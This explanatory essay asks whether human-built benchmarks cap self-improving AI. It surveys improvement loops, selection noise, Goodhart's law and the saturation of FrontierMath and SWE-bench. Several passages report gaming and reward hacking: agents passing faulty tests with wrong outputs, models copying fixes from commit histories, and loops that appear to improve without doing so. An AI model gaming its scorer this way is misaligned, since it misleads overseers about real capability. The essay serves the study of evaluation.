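# Whether benchmark environments built by humans cap how far self-improving AI can go

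## Self-improving AI and the environments that score it

A self-improving AI system makes changes to itself, tests them and keeps the ones that help. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Until recently, nobody could build such a system outside narrow domains. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) searched preprints up to October 2026 and counted 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

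A self-improving system needs a way to find out whether a change to a complicated program helps, does nothing or does damage. Usually it runs a test, and people have built most of the tests. It is an open question whether that limits how far self-improvement can go, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the test people supply.

### One round of a self-improvement loop

An AI agent that fixes software bugs is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Programmers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in code, called the harness, that sends it instructions (the prompt), lets it call tools, stores notes between steps (the memory) and decides what happens after each reply (the control flow). One such agent might have a file-editing tool that requires the model to write out the whole file again to change a single line, and the model introduces new mistakes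 when it rewrites long files.

The harness is a folder of code, so the agent can work on it like any other program. The agent reads the logs of its failed attempts and rewrites its editing tool so that the tool can replace one line at a time. A script then runs the new version on 50 coding tasks. If the old version solved 20 of them and the new one solves 24, the script keeps the new version, and the next round starts from there. If the new version solves only 19, the script discards it. A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle of this kind, in which an AI system changes itself, something tests the change, and the result determines what happens next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, works roughly this way.

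Solving four more tasks may be luck, though. If an agent had an independent 40% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, the number it solved would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5 tasks. An unchanged agent would then beat its own previous score by four or more about one time in four. Real results are less random, because the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, so the true error rate should be lower, but it isn't negligible. Chen and colleagues cite live experiments by Sun and colleagues in which up to 20.7% of promotions under existing evaluation methods were false. A stricter promotion rule reduced that share to zero.

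### What can change, and when the loop is recursive

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair made up of the model's weights θ, which are the numbers set by training, and the scaffold Σ, the paper's term for the harness. One round of improvement replaces θ<sub>t</sub> with θ<sub>t+1</sub> or Σ<sub>t</sub> with Σ<sub>t+1</sub>. Changes to the weights are slower but more stable across tasks, while changes to the scaffold's prompts, memory, tools or control flow are quick and easy to undo. A system can also write or filter its own training data, which changes the weights indirectly. A few systems change the test itself, which raises separate difficulties.

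Much of what is now called recursive self-improvement leaves the model frozen and changes only what is built around it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, gives several examples from software. In one, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent.

Improvement is recursive when the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system building a successor more capable than itself, which then does the same, and so on. The bug-fixing agent qualifies in a small way, because it will use its new editing tool to make its next edit to itself. If a separate, unchanging program proposed the edits instead, the score could rise every round without the loop getting better at finding improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*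 (2026) traces this distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined RSI as growth in a system's capacity to improve rather than in its task performance.

*When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, uses recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a stricter sense, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says nobody has reached that point. Most published systems fit the looser definition, a loop in which each improved version carries out the next round of improvement. The loop can extend beyond a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts research arrangements made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next.

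There is little evidence that self-improving AI systems get better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question, which they call a swap test. It gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 run the swap test. Most of the literature shows that the resulting systems are better without establishing whether the improvers are.

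### Environments and benchmarks

An environment is a program in which an agent acts. It usually has two commands, "reset" and "step". "Reset" returns the environment to its starting condition. For a bug-fixing task, it copies a faulty codebase into a fresh, isolated machine and gives the agent the bug report. "Step" carries out one action from the agent, such as opening a file or running a program, and shows the agent the result. Between steps, the environment holds a state, which in this example is the current contents of the files and any running programs. When the agent stops, a scorer, which many papers call a verifier, scores what it did. For a bug, the scorer typically runs a set of software tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

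Some scorers measure how well a model does, rather than only whether it passes. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The score is how much faster the code runs, and the code must still pass a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figure because it depends on how slow the starting code was.

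A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. SWE-bench, one of the best known, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects and scores each fix with the project's own tests. The set has to stay fixed, or a difference between two scores could come from the tasks instead of the systems. But a fixed set leaves little room to measure further progress once the best systems solve nearly everything in it.

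### Three jobs for an environment

Environments can supply training experience. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, the scorer marks each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks, and any scoring mistakes also affect the weights.

An environment's scores can also determine which changes to an agent are kept, as the scores on the 50 coding tasks do for the bug-fixing agent. This doesn't require changing the model's weights, and the agent may never see the tasks outside the trial.

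The remaining job of an environment is to measure progress for outsiders, such as customers, regulators and other researchers, who cannot inspect the system themselves. This doesn't strictly require an environment. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers publish how well their models predict text in a dataset kept out of training. In OpenAI's own figures, log-perplexity (lower is better) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its recent models.

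Loops go wrong when the same set of tasks is used for all three jobs. Suppose the bug-fixing agent tries a hundred variants of itself on the same 50 tasks and keeps the best. The winning score reflects skill, but also luck and a fit to the quirks of those tasks, so reporting it as the agent's ability would overstate the gain. The remedy is a held-out test, a set of tasks kept out of the loop and used only to check whether its gains are real.

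Chen and colleagues set two conditions for such a check. The tasks must not have been used to choose changes, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge inside the loop. To show why both matter, they cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden answer key did not change, and a robotics study in which revised skills kept passing their tests but the robot never completed the task. Of the 90 RSI studies they coded, 60% report results on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% check two or more complete reruns of the loop. So for a sizeable share of the field, readers cannot reliably tell improvement from luck in selection.

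### Where people come in

People choose the tasks. For training, they decide which kinds of problem the model should practise; for selection, which 50 tasks represent "good at fixing bugs"; and for measurement, what outsiders should care about. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much these choices can matter. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale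 models.

The rubric is a scorer written by people, as are the clock and correctness checks in the speed-up exercise. A scorer used in training has to run automatically, perhaps millions of times, so people tend to write it as code or train a model to stand in for their judgement. One used for selection can be slower. For public measurement, people also have to set the rules of comparison, such as how much computing each system may use.

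Labelling answers is the most laborious part. The upper end of the gap in the supervision experiment could be established only because correct answers were available to train on. Mathematics questions with reference solutions and text samples that people have marked as better or worse require the same work. Labels shape behaviour directly when used in training, and they determine which version or which company's model ranks highest when used for selection or measurement.

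Someone also has to fix the flaws in these benchmarks. Anthropic notes that benchmarks often top out below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. A faulty item makes the system learn the wrong lesson during training, causes a good change to be rejected during selection, and makes the results reported to outsiders inaccurate.

Self-improving programs relied on people in this way long before language models. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, attribute much of its success to its user, who did the scoring by reading the output and removing unproductive rules.

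### From proof to test result

Schmidhuber's own proposal, the Gödel machine of 2003, does away with the person in the middle of the loop. It is a design on paper for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Its makers give it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the future might go, for instance the total reward the machine will collect. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and its own initial code. One part of the program acts in the world, while another searches through formal proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved a statement of this form:

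E[utility | switch to the new code now] > E[utility | keep the old code and go on searching]

where E is the expected value. The right-hand side includes whatever better rewrites the machine might find later, so it does not grab a small gain when waiting is provably worth more. The proof searcher is part of the code as well, and the machine can replace it under the same condition.

Nobody has made self-improvement work at any useful scale by requiring an AI to prove that each rewrite will help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some good rewrites may have no proof. The bigger obstacle in practice is that nobody knows how to prove that a new prompt or editing tool will make a language model fix more bugs in real software.

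Current systems replace the Gödel machine's proof with a test result, which makes the loop possible to run but also weakens it. A score covers only 50 tasks on one occasion, rather than every situation that the axioms describe. Current systems also lose the separation between the utility function, which defines what counts as better, and the proof that a rewrite serves it. In a benchmark loop the same tasks both define improvement and test for it, so any change that raises the score counts as an improvement, whatever else it does. In both designs, people specify in advance what the machine should increase.

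### How much AI research AI did in 2026

The large AI companies run a looser version of the self-improvement loop, in which their staff still take part. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of research.

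In September Anthropic tried a better measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. The figure is awkward because Claude models assessed the work themselves. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how much of each task AI had done, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

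Both numbers come from the company they describe, and outsiders have little to check them against. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found in October that the leading laboratories do not systematically report what share of their research they have automated, and that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

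A partial exception is an assessment published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The data were still Anthropic's, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also covers only "well specified tasks", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and these are presumably also the easiest to write a scorer for.

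## The argument that human-built tests set a ceiling

A self-improvement loop can only use work that somebody knows how to score, so the quality of the scoring may determine how far the loop gets. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator* that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". When they ran a long search with a fixed evaluation procedure, it stalled because all the candidates came to look about equally good.

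Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A loop accumulates only those changes that some test shows to be better.
2. People build that test, and it stays fixed while the loop runs.
3. Past some level of ability, a fixed test stops separating better systems from worse ones.
4. The loop does not accumulate improvements that the test cannot detect.

If all four hold, the loop stops or drifts near the level of the test. For example, once the bug-fixing agent solves all 50 of its coding tasks, no new version can score higher. If the script requires a higher score, it rejects every later change, including the good ones. If it also accepts ties, it accepts any change that doesn't break one of the 50 tasks, whether useful, useless or mildly harmful, so the agent keeps changing without reliably improving.

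A test can measure ability beyond that of the people who wrote it. For example, a scorer that only checks who won a game of chess can rank players far stronger than its author. The argument also concerns only one loop running against one test, so it does not rule out further progress once someone swaps in a harder test. How much the ceiling matters in the long run depends on what is wrong with the test.

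### Five limits that often get run together

Someone who claims that benchmarks cap self-improvement may mean that a test has a maximum score, that it has too few tasks to show small gains, that some of its answers are wrong or an agent can fool its scorer, that it leaves out some abilities, or that people cannot write new tests fast enough. Only some of these problems would limit ability itself, while the others slow progress or hide it.

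Imperfect agents can reach a test's maximum score even when their reliability differs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 tasks (0.99<sup>50</sup>), and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 95% chance. Both will score 100% more often than not, though one is ten times as reliable as the other. Adding tasks of the same kind postpones the problem, because out of 500 the weaker agent would fail about five and the stronger one usually none or one. But an agent that never fails such tasks could still get better at harder work without its score changing. While the test stays in use, its maximum score limits the ability that the loop can select for.

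Having too few tasks causes trouble much earlier, when scores are in the middle of the scale. The bug-fixing agent's score has a standard error of about 3.5 tasks out of 50, or 7 percentage points. Most useful changes to a working agent probably raise its score by less than that. If two versions attempted separate sets of tasks, each set would need about 20,000 tasks for a real gain of one percentage point to equal two standard errors of the difference between their scores.

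Giving both versions the same tasks makes a gain easier to detect, because the tasks on which they agree cancel out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and measured how much the answers changed from one version to the next. With the variances they found, between 0.03 and 0.2 per task, detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 1,200 to 8,000 shared tasks, still far more than 50.

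### Luck in selection

The noise distorts results more when a loop picks the best of many candidates. Suppose 80 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and each takes its own test of 50 tasks. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 67%. That would look like a 17-point gain although nothing had improved.

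Chen and colleagues work out the general case, a "null loop" in which no candidate is better than the starting system. If the errors in their scores are independent, a loop that tries 99 such candidates one after another and keeps each new high score will accept about four of them. The reported gain cannot be negative, and it grows with the number of candidates tried. Real candidates usually attempt the same tasks and share most of their code, which makes their errors similar and the effect smaller. If the errors are identical, the loop accepts no candidates.

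Selection luck is nevertheless large in practice. Hu and Tang fixed the design of their main study in advance and checked each final version on 600 tasks not used for selection. When a loop selected on 16 tasks, its score on those tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. They found the same bias in two published tools for optimising prompts, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's reported gains were too high by up to 26 points and MIPROv2's by up to 7.

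This limit mostly hides the true rate of progress or slows it, and money for more tasks and repeated runs will reduce it. But it can also cause a self-improvement loop to make a system worse. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. When nearly all proposals are harmful, the accepted ones are often those with lucky scores. Hu and Tang show that if every proposal does the same small amount of harm and the loop draws fresh tasks each round, true performance falls steadily even though every accepted change is measured as a gain.

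Most self-improvement loops reuse the same tasks, so a version that got lucky sets a high bar for its successors. This may block good changes as well as bad ones. Larger tests did not reliably solve the problem, since they led to larger real gains on a task of sorting questions by type but not on school mathematics.

### Flawed scorers and Goodhart's law

Now suppose that 5 of the 50 tasks are faulty and reject every correct solution. An agent that does what the bug reports ask cannot score above 90%. If some version scores 94%, it has passed at least two of the faulty tasks, perhaps by writing code that returns the wrong value a mistaken check expects. The script will promote that version over one that does what the reports ask. Above 90%, the loop selects for reward hacking, or raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on getting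 AI agents to write scorers, explains that the loop cannot correct this by itself because it has no other way to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

Selection luck and reward hacking are both cases of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to steer the economy. Selection luck is the mild form, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call "regressional" Goodhart. Anyone who picks the highest value of a noisy measure picks some noise along with the quality they wanted. Scoring the same choice on fresh data removes this luck from the result, because the new noise had no influence on the choice.

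An exploit that works on one task will probably work on the next thousand of the same kind, and more testing with the same scorer makes the false result look more certain. A flawed scorer therefore limits the agent's ability itself. The score may keep rising after the agent has stopped getting better at the work.

### Abilities outside the test

A scorer can be free of errors and still check too little. *Veritas* gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. Its written task is to refund a customer, but company policy also requires it to get confirmation first and report back afterwards. A scorer based only on the written task would give full marks to an agent that skipped both steps, so a self-improvement loop using that scorer would not reward the agent for learning them.

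Attempts to prevent cheating can also narrow a test. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) had language models rewrite a program that trains a small language model, aiming to reach a set level of accuracy in the shortest time. To prevent cheating, their environment replaces the program's formula for measuring error with its own. This also rules out legitimate improvements to that formula, a limitation they accept.

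Because of omissions like these, an agent could become superhuman at whatever the test covers and stay mediocre at everything else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider this a real possibility for AI research as a whole. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work requires, and note that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

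### How fast people can write tests

*Veritas* reports that most tasks companies collect from real use come without a scorer and cannot enter a loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. His company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and there are few people to hire who are very good at such attacks. He warns that going too fast produces "slop".

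If people keep replacing exhausted tests with adequate new ones, human-built tests only slow self-improvement, which stalls after each test is exhausted until the next is ready. They would limit how far AI could improve only if systems reached a point where nobody could write a test that distinguished a better system from a worse one.

### Objections to the premises

A self-improvement loop may be able to get better at some tasks without benchmarking its changes before it keeps them. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a model modify its own harness and weights, and accepted any new version that was valid and ran. In one run without any benchmark feedback, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 73.2% on difficult science questions but fell from 82.0% to 77.2% on factual ones.

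The argument assumes that people build the tests, which may not be true for much longer. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents three hours each to design a test that ranks models as established benchmarks do. The best of these tests put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks. The highest possible score was 91%, because the benchmarks partly disagree with each other. It is unclear whether 75% is good enough to guide a self-improvement loop, and whether an agent could do as well where no human benchmark exists for comparison.

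A fixed test also may not run out of room for improvement. The goal in Jin and colleagues' environment is to reduce training time, which has no preset best score. Between June 2024 and August 2025, a community of programmers cut it from 45 minutes to just under 3, and an AI system then cut almost 3 more seconds. It is unclear how many of the abilities people care about have a similarly open-ended score.

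A self-improvement loop may pick up improvements that its test never measured, because a change that helps with one task often helps with others. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code and keeps an edit if it improves the results of a few minutes of training. In about 700 experiments, it found around 20 changes that transferred. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an older model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. It is unclear how far such benefits can extend beyond the test.

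### What machine-written tests would not fix

Some of the problem would remain even if people had no part in the test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that must decide whether to apply a proposed change to an agent. It proves that, in general, no such program can guarantee that it will both reject every change that fails to improve the agent and never miss an available improvement. The proof covers every computable way of deciding, whoever designed it, including programs that make random choices with a bounded rate of error.

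The guarantees hold again if the loop has a finite list of proposals and counts any higher score on a bounded test as an improvement, as benchmark loops already do. But they then apply only to that test. The theorem therefore supports part of the case for a ceiling, though it doesn't depend on whether humans wrote the test.

Experiments also suggest that models are worse at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini reached a correct solution at least once on 54.7% of problems, but chose a correct one from its attempts on only 41.9%. The stronger model in the comparison had the larger gap. Using a separate model as the judge raised accuracy by 3.5 points when the judge was the more capable of the two, and lowered it by 2.3 points when it was the less capable. If that pattern holds more widely, a suitable judge will be hard to find for a frontier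 model, since no stronger model exists. Formal checks, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, avoid this problem because they don't depend on a judge's ability.

### Who thinks testing is the bottleneck

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that the evaluator was the only bottleneck that recurred everywhere. It ranks the signals a self-improvement loop can use, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal was most reliable. Training a model on its own output works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but deteriorates elsewhere. The typical paper in the survey was only months old, so researchers have not yet tried to replicate much of this evidence.

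*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and states it as a law: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier". The essay on autoresearch also argues that verification is the bottleneck, and adds that bigger models won't fix it, because a system that controls how it is measured will get very good at appearing to improve. *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* makes the argument in economic terms. Each new idea builds on earlier ones, so a loop compounds only if somebody has checked the earlier ideas. Without that check, the rare valuable idea can't be told apart from the failures around it and is worth little more than they are.

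These writers hold that trustworthy checking is scarce, which leaves open who or what might supply more of it. They do not quite claim that human-built tests cap self-improvement permanently. Iacob and colleagues, who state the ceiling most plainly, take it as a reason to build evaluators that improve along with the agents.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts part of the bottleneck view. He expects "narrow superintelligence" in fields such as chess and formal mathematics, where software can generate endless practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly. He doubts that it will spread to other fields, partly because real research is much harder than the tests suggest. By METR's measurements, Claude Mythos Preview was 80% reliable on coding tasks that take a person three hours. On real research tasks inside OpenAI, that company's models reached 80% only for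 work that takes about 15 minutes. As Naam acknowledges, both the models and the tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Compute, data or judgement

Economists who study self-improving AI list a number of other inputs that could run short. Cunningham and colleagues name human labour, computing power for experiments, for running models and for training, and data. Their model asks when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The condition is:

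(effect of algorithms on further algorithmic progress) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. In ordinary industries it is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. With current data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% and rising. Naam is more pessimistic and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A bad test would be one of several drags in this model, weakening the effect of capability on progress.

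Whether computing power is the tightest limit depends on whether researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, more research work can replace missing computing power, and if it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits progress.

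The study's estimate was 2.58 when it counted the total computing power available for research, and about zero when it counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether new ideas need to be tested at full scale. The study can't settle this, because it has only 27 data points and assumes a constant ratio of research to training compute. If full-scale trials are necessary, the compute bottleneck is also a kind of testing bottleneck, because people know how to write the test but don't have enough compute to run it often.

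Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the limit is real-world data. He told Transformer that AI research depends on skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters, and that nobody has recorded most of this knowledge. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

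Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought doubts that a data shortage would last. He argues that a much more efficient learning algorithm must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems use, and that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. On this optimistic account, an algorithm that had learned law, games and drug discovery from digital environments might need only a small set of human-made tasks, but it would still need them to confirm that it generalises.

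A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly dismisses the argument that better training environments will push progress above its existing trend. If a shortage of good environments were the main limit on progress, better ones should noticeably speed it up.

The remaining candidate is research judgement, the ability to choose which problems and ideas deserve attention. Chen, Wang and Qu report that Anthropic regards this as the main reason people are still involved. They split it into first deciding what is worth testing, which no scorer can do, and then checking whether the chosen direction worked, which is a matter of testing.

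*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence that judgement is the tighter limit at present. In this benchmark, AI agents work on ten research codebases and try to improve the algorithm by which a model learns. Their results are scored with an evaluation they never see, on a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. Across 29 configurations of six AI systems, the average was 0.166 and the best system reached 0.250, so the test's maximum score was not what held these agents back. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 never touched how the model learns. Those that did averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest. Telling the agents to reason for longer raised the share that tried to change how the model learns from 8% to 64%, but they mostly recovered a competent standard method instead of inventing a better one.

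## FrontierMath, SWE-bench and METR's task suite: tests that ran out

Agents still score in the lower half of AI4AI-Bench's scale, but AI systems have saturated other tests that people built, in one case within ten months. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The ceiling argument depends on the assumption that every fixed test eventually saturates. Between February and September 2026, FrontierMath Tier 4, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and METR's task suite all stopped being much use for ranking the best models, though they failed in different ways.

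### FrontierMath Tier 4

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch keeps all but 12 problems private so that models can't look up the answers. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Nobody has to read a proof, which makes the test easy to grade but restricts it to problems whose answers a program can check.

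Epoch completed Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, on 30 June 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Two weeks later, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best score was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be three problems. Several other leading models solved none. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, or 40 of 41 private problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after completing it.

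OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has some of the answers, which may have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved eight problems at least once over two runs. Five of those were among the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, so memorised answers don't explain the result, at least for that model.

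A bigger problem was errors in the benchmark itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a faulty grader in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. In May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven.

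The scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable. If correct answers to all 19 of those Tier 4 problems were marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. That is ten times the best early score, so most of the improvement must be real. But if Epoch had left the set unchanged, scores would probably have levelled off in the sixties, and people might have mistaken that for a limit of the models.

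### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified leveled off in this way. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, drew its bug reports and tests from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the tasks were unfair because the reports were vague or the tests were too specific. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

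Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve as written.

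Most often, the tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the model could not have inferred. In other cases, the tests covered work that the task didn't describe. The developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the SWE-bench task described only one of them but tested for all three.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose them because a model kept failing them, and models fail broken problems more often than sound ones. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, a programmer who did exactly what the reports asked would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Some of those 362 may have the opposite flaw, with tests so weak that a wrong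 fix passes.

Some of the points that models earned were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for at least some tasks, so these had been in their training data.

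OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This matters for self-improving systems because some, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use SWE-bench tasks to decide which versions of themselves to keep.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released the previous September. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) promised harder and more varied tasks, built on code that models had not yet seen. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its support in July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark.

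OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how the company checked the benchmark. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, separately from the agents, and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is thus a share of the whole public set, unlike its figure for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

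A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high when about 30% of the tasks are broken, because even a model that passed every sound task must also have passed many broken ones. According to the engineers, the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

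Both coding benchmarks had the same weakness. Developers write bug reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular fix. This material is easy to collect, but it often doesn't make a fair benchmark. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write benchmark tasks from scratch.

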